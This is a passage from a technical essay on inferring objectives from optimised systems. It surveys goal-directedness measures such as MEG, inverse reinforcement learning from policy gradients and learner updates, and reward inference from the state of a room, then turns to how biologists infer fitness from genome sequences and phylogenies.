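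One of their theorems shows that if a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, its MEG for the intermediate variable is at least as high as for the target. They see this as an advantage, because an agent with goals for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer need not look far ahead. But it also means that a high score for a variable doesn't show that the variable is the system's final goal, since a means to that goal may score higher than the goal itself.

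They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up, towards the cliff. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment varied how often an otherwise optimal policy chose a random action, from 10% to 90% of the time. As the policy became more random, MEG fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best utility function found using a network with 256 hidden units, so a mostly random policy did not appear goal-directed towards anything.

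The other experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column, with an optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, but MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agents went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

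This result is wrong for anyone trying to recover a selection objective, because the policies were optimal for the wide goal and the measure scored a narrow one higher. Kosoy's measure has a similar tendency. If one random policy in 256 reaches some goal square as reliably as the agent, and one in 1,024 reaches the nearest goal square as reliably, the wide goal scores 8 bits and the narrow one 10. The narrow goal then ranks higher unless it takes at least two more bits to describe.

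MEG also depends on the situations in which the system acts. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the environment and so get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate a true goal from one that correlates with it, as adding a blue door to the all-red mazes would, but they leave this to future work.

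### Two agents with the same source code

A further argument is that no method could infer a utility function from a program alone, because two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions. For example, two copies of a trading program might each try to increase the balance of "my account", with one connected to Anna's account and the other to Ben's. If a utility function ranks states of the world, the first copy prefers that Anna has the money and the second prefers that Ben has it. A rule that takes only the source code must return the same utility function for both copies, so it must be wrong about at least one.

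What the word "my" in the code refers to depends on where the program runs. Reward learners have the same feature, since two identical ones will each try to increase their own reward signal.

One response is to define utility over the agent's own viewpoint. Each copy then maximises the balance it observes, and the code determines a single utility function for both. Reinforcement learning usually does this by making reward depend on what the agent observes. But Kosoy points out that agents can also care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that utility functions based on different agents' viewpoints have different domains, which makes it hard to define when two agents want the same thing.

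The viewpoint definition answers the argument if the question is what the parameters contain, but we can't learn from it what the program will do to the world. The two traders have the same utility function but may be bidding against each other, and we have to find out which account each one is connected to before we know whom it works for. Similarly, we could infer the price of fuel from the heating controller's gain only if we knew the room.

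Kosoy and Appel instead use utility functions that rank facts about which computations the universe runs, and that may refer to the agent's source code. This lets them distinguish an agent that maximises "my own happiness" from one that maximises "Alice's happiness". However, identical copies have identical source code, so "my" refers to all of them. In the construction they suggest for selfish agents, the best-off copy determines the loss for every copy. This would be an odd way to describe two identical traders that each try to increase only their own balance.

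Someone with the program can at least find out whether its goal depends on its location. Suppose we move Anna's copy to Ben's computer. If it starts working for Ben, its goal was to put money in the account of whoever's computer it runs on. If it looks for a way to send the money to Anna, its goal was about Anna specifically.

### Testing the definitions

We have reason to trust a definition of goal-directedness if it gives the right answer for systems whose goals we already know. The tests described here are small. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* reports a simple implementation of its formula with very short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments. Such tests can confirm that a formula behaves as intended or expose a bias, as the wide goal in CliffWorld did. But we can't learn from them whether the method would work on people, who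 may be bad at getting what they want.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* treats that as an open empirical question. If people turn out to be reasonably competent at pursuing what they value, the formula could recover a good approximation of their values. If they score poorly on every utility function they would endorse, it will return a simpler function that they would not want maximised. The paper considers the first outcome more likely.

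Both approaches also raise practical problems when applied to large networks. To compute MEG, researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable when there are many variables. PreDCA requires a list of the programs that a world model represents, and *Finding Goals in the World Model* says it is unclear, even in principle, how to get such a list from a neural network.

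MEG uses a system's parameters only to determine its policy, so two networks with the same policy always get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues hope to change this by letting the candidate utility functions depend on a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. MEG could then detect that a network acts to bring about something it represents internally, even if the analyst had not included it among the variables.

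## What simulations show about learners and the states they leave behind

Some methods use a system's parameters directly, by working out how a small change to each one would affect the system's performance. Researchers have tested these methods on artificial agents whose reward the researchers chose, so they could compare the recovered reward with the true one.

### When no small change helps

If a policy's parameters are locally optimal, no small change to them raises the *return*, which is the expected discounted total reward. The slope of the return with respect to each parameter must therefore be zero. The list of these slopes is the *policy gradient*. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, use this fact to recover rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable quantities such as time taken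 or energy used. The return is then a weighted sum too:

*J*(*θ*) = *ω*₁*J*₁(*θ*) + *ω*₂*J*₂(*θ*) + …

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *ω*₁ is the weight on the first feature, and *J*₁ is that feature's expected discounted total. Setting the slope to zero for each parameter *θ*ₖ gives

*ω*₁ ∂*J*₁/∂*θ*ₖ + *ω*₂ ∂*J*₂/∂*θ*ₖ + … = 0.

These equations are linear in the weights, with one equation for each parameter and one unknown for each feature.

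Suppose that a delivery robot has a single parameter, its speed, and that its maker settled on 6 km/h. At *v* km/h, a delivery takes 36/*v* minutes and uses *v*²/4 units of battery. At 6 km/h, going faster saves time at a rate of 1 minute per extra km/h and uses battery at a rate of 3 units. These effects cancel only if the maker gave a minute three times the weight of a unit of battery. (The calculation for the pole controller's lean and push worked in the same way.)

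The equation gives only the ratio of the weights. It would also hold if both were negative, because the slope is zero at the worst speed as well as the best. Pirotta and Restelli therefore require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which gives 0.75 for time and 0.25 for battery. This rules out a maker who wanted slow deliveries and flat batteries, but only because the analyst has already decided which direction is good for each feature.

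A third feature can make the answer ambiguous. Suppose tyre wear rises by one unit for each extra km/h. The robot still gives only one equation, which holds if the weights on time, battery and tyres are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, or 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or any weighted average of those two sets. In general, finding the ratios between *q* weights requires at least *q* − 1 parameters that affect the features in different ways.

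Extra parameters do not help if two features always rise and fall together, such as minutes on the road and minutes away from the depot, or if the system cannot affect a feature. Pirotta and Restelli remove redundant features before solving, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. This makes the answer unique, but the maker may have cared about a removed feature.

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, constructs its own features so that every combination of them gives a zero gradient. It then chooses the reward that most heavily penalises departures from the observed policy. For the delivery robot, a small change in speed reduces the reward more than twice as much under the battery explanation as under the tyre explanation, so this rule would favour the battery explanation. Like Ng and Russell's preference for the widest margin, the rule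 picks one answer but doesn't provide evidence that the maker didn't care about tyres.

The method also assumes that the maker found the optimum. If the maker had stopped at 5.5 km/h because the budget ran out, the same calculation would give a minute only 2.3 times the weight of a unit of battery. With several parameters, there may be no weights that make every slope zero. The method then returns the weights that come closest, as does the method of Keshavarz and colleagues. Pirotta and Restelli trust these weights only if the remaining gradient is small, and how small it must be depends on the problem.

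Calculating the slopes requires a model of the environment or recorded runs of the system. If the analyst uses recorded runs, errors in the slopes cause errors in the weights. Pirotta and Restelli prove a bound on the errors in the weights that depends on how large the slope errors are compared with the differences between the features' slopes. The bound provides no guarantee if the slope errors are as large as those differences.

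The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't involve finding the best policy for each candidate reward. In a five-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with 1,000 recorded runs, solving the equations took less than two seconds.

### Watching a system learn

A finished robot gives one equation, but a robot that is still learning gives a new one each time it changes its speed. In 2020, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, proposed a method for recovering the reward from a sequence of policies. They assume that each update moves the parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest:

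Δ*ₜ* = *αₜGₜω*.

Here Δ*ₜ* is the change in the parameters at step *t*, *αₜ* is the learning rate, and *Gₜ* is the table of slopes, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. The estimate is the set of weights that minimises the total squared difference between the two sides over all the updates. It has an explicit formula:

*ω̂* = (Σ *αₜ*²*Gₜ*ᵀ*Gₜ*)⁻¹ Σ *αₜGₜ*ᵀΔ*ₜ*.

The inverse exists if the updates, taken together, involve the features in different enough ways.

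Suppose that the delivery robot starts at 3 km/h with a learning rate of 0.1, and that its true weights are 3 for time and 1 for battery. At that speed, the slopes are 4 minutes saved and 1.5 units of battery used. The return's slope is 3 × 4 − 1.5 = 10.5, so the speed rises by 1.05. At 4.05 km/h the slope is 4.56, and the speed rises by about 0.46. An observer who knows the learning rate has two equations:

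4*ω*₁ − 1.5*ω*₂ = 10.5
2.19*ω*₁ − 2.03*ω*₂ = 4.56

Solving them gives weights of 3 and 1, whereas the finished robot gave only their ratio. A third update would also reveal the weight on tyre wear, because the slope for battery use increases with speed and the slope for tyre wear does not.

If the learning rate is constant but unknown, the observer again knows only the ratios. If it can change at every step, the observer can tell from the two updates only that going faster was better both times. Ramponi and colleagues estimate the learning rates together with the weights, alternately holding one fixed and solving for the other. This can work for systems with several parameters, because the direction of an update doesn't depend on the learning rate.

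The size and direction of an update also depend on which numbers the system adjusts. A robot that stored minutes per kilometre instead of speed would learn at a different pace given the same reward. Someone who only watches the robot has to assume the form of its policy and fit the parameters to its actions, while someone with copies of the parameters saved during training can read them directly. The final parameters alone are not enough, because the method also requires earlier ones.

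Ramponi and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid, or *GridWorld*. It had five regions with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and the region with a reward of 0 sent the agent back to the start. In one experiment the observer had the learner's true policy parameters. The observer could recover the rewards from a single update when it had enough runs to estimate the slopes well. When it had only five runs of 20 steps each, watching several updates made up for the noise.

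In another GridWorld experiment, the observer had to estimate the parameters from each learner's actions. The method recovered the reward weights from all four learners, although only one followed the policy gradient. The baseline, an earlier method called Learning from a Learner, assumes that the policy improves at every update. It failed on the gradient-following learner and needed more updates for two of the others.

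The remaining tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one task an arm reached for a target, and in the other a one-legged robot hopped forward. The learner used PPO, a popular training algorithm that doesn't follow the plain gradient. The observers inferred a reward from updates 10 to 20 and trained a new agent on it. Ramponi and colleagues then scored that agent on the true reward.

Their method found a useful reward for both tasks, although the new arm learned more slowly than the original. Learning from a Learner failed on the hopper. A third method, T-REX, infers rewards from ranked examples of behaviour. It succeeded on the hopper but failed on the arm.

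The comparison somewhat favoured Ramponi and colleagues' own method. For the hopper, they gave it two features, the distance moved and the squared size of the action, so it only had to weigh progress against effort, while the other two methods had to learn a reward with a neural network. Besides, a wrong reward can score well in the environment where the observer inferred it.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Their observer sees only states and actions, and one run is too short to show what the policy was at the time, so they group consecutive runs and fit one policy to each group. Larger groups provide more data but mix policies that differ more, and the paper's error bound contains a term for each effect. They test the method on simple motion-planning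 problems. The method removes the need to choose features, but it assumes that the learner uses the REINFORCE update rule with a small learning rate that the observer knows.

### What an observed update rules out

Biologists who study learning in the brain usually can't assume that synapses follow a gradient. Bredenberg and Savin ask what an observer could infer from knowing only that a rule for changing synaptic weights always lowers some loss *L*. A small update Δ*W* lowers *L* if its product with the gradient of *L* is negative:

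∇*L* · Δ*W* < 0.

We cannot tell from a system's finished weights, or from updates of this kind, whether it was trained to minimise *L* or *e* to the power *L*. By the chain rule, the gradient of the exponential is the gradient of *L* multiplied by a positive number, so every update that lowers one loss also lowers the other.

Ramponi and colleagues can do better because they make stronger assumptions. If each update equals a known learning rate times the gradient, its size helps distinguish *L* from its exponential, because the two losses generally produce updates of different sizes. If the learning rate can take any value at each step, the two losses can produce identical updates, and only the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features rules out the exponential.

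An update can still exclude many objectives. Suppose we know only that each small change in the delivery robot's speed was an improvement. If it speeds up from 4.05 km/h, a minute must have at least 0.92 times the weight of a unit of battery. If another robot with the same reward slows down from 8 km/h, a minute must have at most 7.1 times that weight. As the two robots approached 6 km/h, this range would narrow towards 3.

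With many parameters, though, a single update is weak evidence of the objective. It lowers every loss whose gradient points more than 90 degrees away from it, and about half of all possible gradient directions do.

### Inferring preferences from a room

Sometimes an observer sees only the state an optimiser left behind, not the optimiser or its updates. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that Alice asks to go to a purple door. The shortest path runs over a vase, and Alice forgot to mention that the robot shouldn't break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

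Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and always had two equally short routes, one of which runs over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the chance that the vase survives all ten crossings is 1 in 1,024. If she cares enough to take the other route 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. An intact vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares. A vase in a corner that she never passes would survive either way, so finding it intact is no evidence about what she wants.

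The method of Shah and colleagues, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to every possible history. The probability of finding the room in state *s* if Alice's reward has weights *ω* is

*p*(*s* | *ω*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *s* | *ω*),

where the sum runs over every history *h* of states and actions that ends in *s*. They assume that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and that the robot knows how the environment works. The method looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely. At each step, it calculates how ordinary IRL would change the weights to make each history likelier, and averages these changes according to how probable each history is given the room.

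*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that the method mainly detects effort. Keeping a vase intact takes care, so few rewards lead to an intact vase. Vases gather dust under almost any reward, so a dusty vase isn't a sign that Alice likes dust.

Shah and colleagues built several small gridworlds in which the robot's instructions left out part of what Alice wanted. They compared a robot that used both the instructions and the inferred reward with three others. One followed the instructions alone, another was also penalised for changing any feature of the room, and a third was also penalised for making other states harder to reach. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

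| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Power the train, as instructed | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Power the train without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
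| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot penalised for changes broke the moving train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot with the inferred reward learned to pick apples from seeing two in a basket. It also put a battery in the train after seeing that the train was running and one of two batteries was gone. It could hardly tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, so it gave some weight to both. That did no harm here, but a robot rewarded for getting rid of batteries could cause trouble in another house.

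The robot failed in the last row because Shah and colleagues had given it Alice's starting position, and no sensible route from there passed the vase. When they instead specified only that she could have started anywhere, the robot's inference included routes that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

The results also depended on how long the robot thought Alice had been there. If it assumed too short a time, it learned little about what she wanted. If it assumed too long, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at finding tasks to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps does not seem to want apples very much.

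In this example the room is the optimised system, and its selection objective is whatever Alice was pursuing. A trained network's weights are also a state that an optimiser left behind. In principle, a researcher could score a candidate reward by the probability that training on it would have produced those weights, summing over the possible starting weights and data orders. If training on the candidate would almost certainly have changed a weight that shows no sign of change, that would count against the candidate, just as the intact vase does. For a large network, as for most real rooms, the sum would have too many terms to calculate.

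### Simulating backwards

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) made the sum manageable by sampling histories instead of listing them. They trained one network to predict the previous action and another to predict the previous state, and used both to simulate backwards from the observed state. They then simulated forwards from the start of those histories, using a policy trained on the current reward. If the forward runs broke the vase and the backward runs did not, the method lowered the reward for broken vases.

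Another network learned the features from examples of movement, but the reward remained a weighted sum of them. Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state contains too little information to learn both the features and their weights. A reward that could take any form might give 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other, much like the cost (*u* + *Kx*)² for a controller.

They tested the method in MuJoCo with 1, 10 or 50 states from an agent trained on the true reward. As a check, they also tried a much simpler rule that ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble the average of the observed ones. For a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah, the average scores from 10 states were:

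| Task | Original agent | Simulating the past | Averaging features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 |

The simple rule did far better on the backwards-running task. A state in the simulator includes speeds as well as positions, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows its speed and direction. Good scores on these tasks are therefore little evidence that reconstructing the past helps.

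Balancing a pendulum is better evidence, because the simple rule scored less than 10 out of 1,000 and the full method scored about 300. But the full method's results varied widely between its three runs, and the data for learning the features included some from an expert that could already balance the pendulum. The full method also learned from a single state how to make the cheetah balance on its front leg, which the simple rule could not do. Lindner and colleagues judged this by eye because there was no true reward to score it against.

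### Features, environments and learning rules

Most of these experiments start with a list of features that includes those in the agent's objective. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would have to write that list without knowing the objective. If the delivery robot's maker cared about time and tyres but the list had only time and battery, the equation at 6 km/h would still have an exact solution, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake. Learning the features from data does not always solve this problem. Lindner and colleagues used hand-written features in the vase gridworld because a network could have learned that the doors mattered only from their location.

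The experimenters also know the environment, or can run a simulator of it as often as they like. Without that knowledge, a robot could not tell which parts of a room a person had arranged. Even with a simulator, Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train, and limited their simulated histories to ten steps so that errors would not build up. Real rooms usually have more than one occupant, and the state of the room may be a compromise that none of them wanted. Some good features of the world don't come from human effort. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Their method would not infer that anyone wants it, because people did not put it there.

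The observer also has to assume a learning rule, although Ramponi and colleagues' method still worked under several violations of that assumption. Many training algorithms add *momentum*, which carries part of each update into the next. With momentum, training might still be increasing a delivery robot's speed at 6.2 km/h, although its best speed is 6. An observer who assumed plain gradient steps would conclude that a minute has at least 3.3 times the weight of a unit of battery, when the true figure is 3. Evolution changes genomes by a different rule, so biologists who want to infer fitness from genomes have to model mutation and chance as well as selection.

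## What genome data reveal about fitness

A genome is a set of parameters, and its selection objective is fitness. Biologists therefore know what kind of quantity natural selection raised, whether or not the organisms pursue it. They usually don't know its values, such as how much fitter a bacterium is with one version of a gene than with another.

Biologists also know a good deal about the optimisation process. *Mutation* changes genomes at random. *Selection* means that carriers of some variants leave more offspring on average. *Drift* is the effect of luck, which can spread a harmful variant or wipe out a useful one. Most new variants soon disappear, but occasionally one reaches *fixation*, meaning that every member of the population carries it.

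### From fitness to frequencies

Suppose that 1,000 bacteria all carry version A of a gene, and that a mutation produces a single copy of version B. If B makes no difference to fitness, its chance of fixation is 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out what happens in the long run when fitness does differ. Teufel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Using the Mutation-Selection Framework to Characterize Selection on Protein Sequences*, give their approximation for the chance that a mutant with fitness *f*ᵦ takes over a population of size *N* with fitness *f*ₐ:

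*P* = (1 − (*f*ₐ/*f*ᵦ)²) / (1 − (*f*ₐ/*f*ᵦ)²ᴺ).

If B is 0.1% fitter than A, a single B in a population of As has about a 2.3 in 1,000 chance of fixation. A single A in a population of Bs has a 0.31 in 1,000 chance. The less fit variant can therefore replace the fitter one, but the reverse is 7.4 times as likely.

Suppose also that mutation turns A into B as often as B into A. Over a very long time, the population must switch from A to B as often as it switches back. Each opportunity to switch to B is 7.4 times as likely to succeed, so the population has to spend 7.4 times as long with B as with A. (One consequence, which Sella and Hirsh point out, is that harmful replacements are as frequent as beneficial ones in this steady state. A basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution had held otherwise.)

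Dividing the formula for *P* by the same formula with A and B exchanged gives (*f*ᵦ/*f*ₐ)²ᴺ⁻². For any number of genotypes, the long-run probability of genotype *g* is

*p*(*g*) = exp(*νF*(*g*))/*Z*,

where *F*(*g*) is the logarithm of fitness, *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *ν* is 2*N* − 2 in this example.

This formula has the same form as a Boltzmann-rational policy, with log fitness in place of the action value and 1/*ν* in place of the temperature. In the long run, an advantage of 0.1% makes B only 1.2 times as common as A in a population of 100, but about 480 million times as common in a population of 10,000. Large populations are therefore close to perfect optimisers, and their genomes can show which version is best but hardly anything about how large its advantage is.

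IRL usually assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Here, Boltzmann rationality follows from a model of mutation, reproduction and death, each of which biologists can study separately. According to *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, population size can stand for inverse temperature only while the environment stays the same, because the probabilities depend only on the product of population size and a second quantity that may change with the environment.

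### From frequencies back to fitness

Suppose a gene has three versions, with long-run frequencies of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The calculation is the same as for the navigation program, which chose its routes with these probabilities. The logarithms of the ratios between successive frequencies are 1.25 and 0.69. In a population of 1,000, *ν* is 1,998, and dividing the logarithms by *ν* shows that the first version is 0.063% fitter than the second, and the second 0.035% fitter than the third. In a population of 10,000, the same frequencies would imply differences about a tenth as large. Without knowing the population size, one can infer only that the first difference is 1.8 times the second.

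Mutation can distort even that ratio. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* explains that, in the steady state, a genotype's frequency is proportional to exp(*νF*) times the frequency it would have without selection. If mutation alone would produce the first version half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, we divide 0.70 by 0.50 and the other two frequencies by 0.25. The first gap then falls from 1.25 to 0.56, while the second stays at 0.69. More than half of the first version's apparent advantage came from mutation. Ignoring this would be the same kind of mistake as taking a person's bias for a preference.

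The formula also requires mutations to be rare enough that each new one either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next one arises (*Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*). The whole population then carries the same version most of the time, so the 0.70 is the share of time that one population spends with the first version, or the share of many separately evolving populations that have it. It can't be found by counting living bacteria in one population. Fitness and population size must also stay constant for long enough to reach the steady state.

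### Fitness site by site

Biologists can't watch a population for millions of years, so they compare the same gene in many species or virus strains. They align the sequences so that corresponding positions, or *sites*, share a column, and reconstruct the family tree, or *phylogeny*, that connects them. They then estimate fitness at each site using *mutation-selection models*, which Halpern and Bruno introduced in 1998. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each specified by a *codon*, or three letters of DNA. As Teufel and colleagues explain, the rate at which one codon replaces another in these models is proportional to the mutation rate times the chance of fixation. A program then finds the fitness values that make the observed sequences most likely.

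A gene with 300 codons has 5,700 such values, 19 for each site, because there are 20 amino acids and only the differences between them count. Researchers disagree about how to estimate so many. The program swMutSel treats every site separately and estimates that a large share of mutations are very harmful. MG-MutSelDP assumes that sites fall into a limited number of types and estimates that mutations are nearly neutral or mildly harmful. Critics of swMutSel think its very harmful mutations are an artefact of having too many parameters, but it was slightly more reliable in a simulated comparison with 512 species. Estimates of how harmful mutations are depend partly on the analyst's prior assumptions about sites.

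In *Efficient inference, potential, and limitations of site-specific substitution models*, Puller, Sagulenko and Neher (2020) tested how accurately they could estimate each site's *preferences*, the long-run frequencies of its possible letters. They used simulated sets of 100 to 3,000 gene sequences, each with 1,000 sites. When they knew the ancestral sequences, the average squared error was inversely proportional to the number of changes per site, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many changes. Without the ancestral sequences, their estimates were still accurate when the branches of the tree added up to well over ten changes per site.

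Simply counting the letters in each column gave poor estimates, even for very diverse sequences. Suppose 60 out of 100 viruses have an A at some site because they inherited it unchanged from one ancestor. Counting them as 60 separate observations in favour of A would overstate the evidence, since they reflect only one event in the viruses' history.

Accounting for the tree solves part of this problem, but the tree may be uncertain. Two viruses may have the same letter at a site because the site strongly prefers that letter, because it mutates slowly, or because the viruses separated recently. Puller and colleagues found these explanations hard to tell apart when they estimated preferences, mutation rates and branch lengths together. They kept underestimating branch lengths even when their estimated preferences were close to the truth.

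They also applied the method to *pol*, an HIV gene, and compared the results with fitness costs from an earlier analysis of viral diversity within patients. Both analyses ranked the changes in mostly the same order of harm, but the inferred scores rose with the logarithm of the fitness cost rather than with the cost itself. This relationship explained about half of the variation for single letters of the genome and a third for amino acids. Puller and colleagues suggest that different patients' immune systems may select for different changes, which would blur the effects across the whole epidemic.

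HIV suits the method because thousands of its sequences are available, and they differ from each other at about 10% of sites. More distant relatives would provide more changes to count, but the preferences themselves shift over such distances because the effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the gene (*epistasis*).

### Why infinite data would not be enough

Many researchers allow for epistasis by modelling whole proteins. They fit a probability distribution to the known sequences of a protein family and use the logarithm of a sequence's probability as an estimate of its fitness. Sella and Hirsh's formula justifies this if the sequences are independent samples from the long-run distribution. Real sequences are not independent, because they share ancestors and many have not had time to diverge.

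In *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022) distinguish the *stationary distribution*, which reflects fitness, from the *data distribution*, which an unlimited number of present-day sequences would reveal. In one example, they simulate a single trait whose stationary distribution is a bell curve and let it evolve along a random family tree. The values at the tips of the tree do not follow the bell curve, however many tips there are. A second run with a new tree gives a very different distribution.

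They then prove that sequences alone cannot determine fitness. No sample is large enough to expose the effects of ancestry, even though related sequences are correlated and unrelated ones are not. The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that the probability of a dataset does not depend on the order of its sequences. That is reasonable when all the sequences come from the present day and nothing else distinguishes them.

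De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a probability distribution at random, once, and then drawn every item from it independently. Suppose a person takes a coin from a bag of variously bent coins and tosses it forever. The tosses are correlated for anyone who doesn't know which coin it is, because a run of heads makes further heads more likely. An observer can learn from the tosses only how bent this coin is, not how the person chose it.

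In genome data, both fitness and ancestry shape the data distribution *p*₀. Suppose the log fitness were instead ln *p*₀(*g*)/*ν*. According to Sella and Hirsh's formula, populations that evolved separately for long enough under this alternative would produce data with exactly the same distribution. Every such dataset can therefore be explained without shared ancestry. The alternative has the same form as *λ* ln *π*, the reward that the vacuum received for doing what it already did.

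Two sequences may be similar to each other and different from a third because they are close relatives, or because both are near the same fitness peak. More sequences of the same kind don't help distinguish between these explanations.

The theorem allows fitness to be any function of the whole sequence. Puller and colleagues rule out most of the alternatives by assuming that each site contributes independently, since a fitness function that reproduced the effects of ancestry would usually need epistasis (interactions between sites). But Weinstein and colleagues argue that fitness may remain undetermined even when the tree and the form of the fitness function are known. In the extreme case, if all the branches have zero length, every sequence is identical, and even an infinite dataset contains only one sample of what evolution favours.

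### How a wrong model can be more accurate

Despite this, the models predict laboratory measurements of proteins and help identify mutations that cause disease. Weinstein and colleagues considered two possible reasons. Real sequences may be diverse enough for the data distribution to reflect fitness after all. Or the models may succeed because they are *misspecified*, meaning they cannot match the data distribution.

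To see how the second could happen, suppose that two mutations have no effect on fitness, and that the second one arose in a descendant of the first. Of 100 sequences, 40 have neither mutation, 30 have only the first and 30 have both. None has only the second, so a perfect model of the data gives that combination a probability of zero, as if it were lethal. Since 60% of sequences have the first mutation and 30% have the second, a model that treats the sites independently gives the missing combination a probability of 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Its true probability in the stationary distribution is 25%.

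Weinstein and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement occurs if the model can come close enough to the stationary distribution but not to the data distribution. The proof covers models with independent sites and models with interactions between pairs of sites, but not neural networks in general.

To find out which explanation holds for real proteins, they had to compare existing models with the data distribution, which nobody can observe directly. They estimated it with BEAR, a flexible model that converges to the data distribution whatever its shape and gives a range of plausible distributions. They then tested whether an existing model predicted fitness better than nearly all the distributions in that range, using 37 laboratory experiments on the effects of mutations and clinical records of disease-causing mutations in 97 human genes.

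| Tests | Existing model | Model better | Data distribution better | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 experiments | Independent sites | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| 37 experiments | EVE, a neural network | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 37 experiments | Wavenet, a neural network | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| 97 genes | Independent sites | 31 | 5 | 61 |
| 97 genes | EVE | 46 | 4 | 47 |

For most of the experiments, a perfect model of unlimited sequences would predict the effects of mutations less well than existing models do. The results for disease genes are weaker, probably because each gene has only a handful of clinical labels.

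In a further test, Weinstein and colleagues gradually gave a neural network more freedom to match the sequences. As its description of the sequences improved, its predictions of fitness got worse. The original network predicted fitness better than the data distribution in 28 of the 37 experiments and worse in six.

These comparisons don't establish that ancestry causes the distortion in the data. Biologists sequence some species far more than others, which could have a similar effect. Also, the experiments measured properties such as how well a protein works, which may differ from how many offspring an organism with that protein would leave.

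### What the shape of a tree adds

Ancestry can also be evidence of fitness, because fitter organisms have more descendants and their part of the family tree branches more quickly. In *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014) use this to rank strains of a virus without knowing what any of its mutations do. They assume that the population reproduces asexually under constant pressure to adapt, and that fitness changes through many mutations with small effects. Their algorithm works along the tree to estimate how fit each ancestor and sampled virus was. A simpler score, which adds up the lengths of all the branches around a point in the tree and gives nearby ones more weight, was almost as accurate.

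Inferred and true fitness had a rank correlation of about 0.5 in simulated populations of 20,000, with samples of 200 sequences. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.) Neher and colleagues then used influenza sequences from each year between 1995 and 2013 to predict which strain would be closest to the following winter's viruses. The predictions were informative in 16 of the 19 years, and close to the best possible in about 30% of them.

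This does not contradict the theorem of Weinstein and colleagues. The explanation without shared ancestry still fits the sequences just as well, but Neher and colleagues rule it out by assuming that similar influenza viruses are relatives, which nobody doubts. The following winter's viruses then provide a check that the original sequences could not. However, the method only ranks the strains that exist at one moment, and can't score a genotype that has not yet appeared. It would also fail if evolution depended on rare mutations with large effects, because any strain might be the next to acquire one.

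### Samples through time

If biologists know when each sequence was collected, the order of the data carries information, so the sequences are no longer exchangeable and the proof no longer applies. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 carries a variant with a 5% advantage. After 30 generations, selection alone would raise its share to 82%, whereas drift would typically move it by about 9 percentage points. Under selection, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.05 per generation, which equals the advantage. Long-run frequencies could not separate the advantage from the population size, but this estimate does not require the population size. Similarly, a robot that was still learning revealed the size of its reward weights, while the finished robot revealed only their ratio. With a 1% advantage, the variant would reach only 57%, a change that drift could easily produce.

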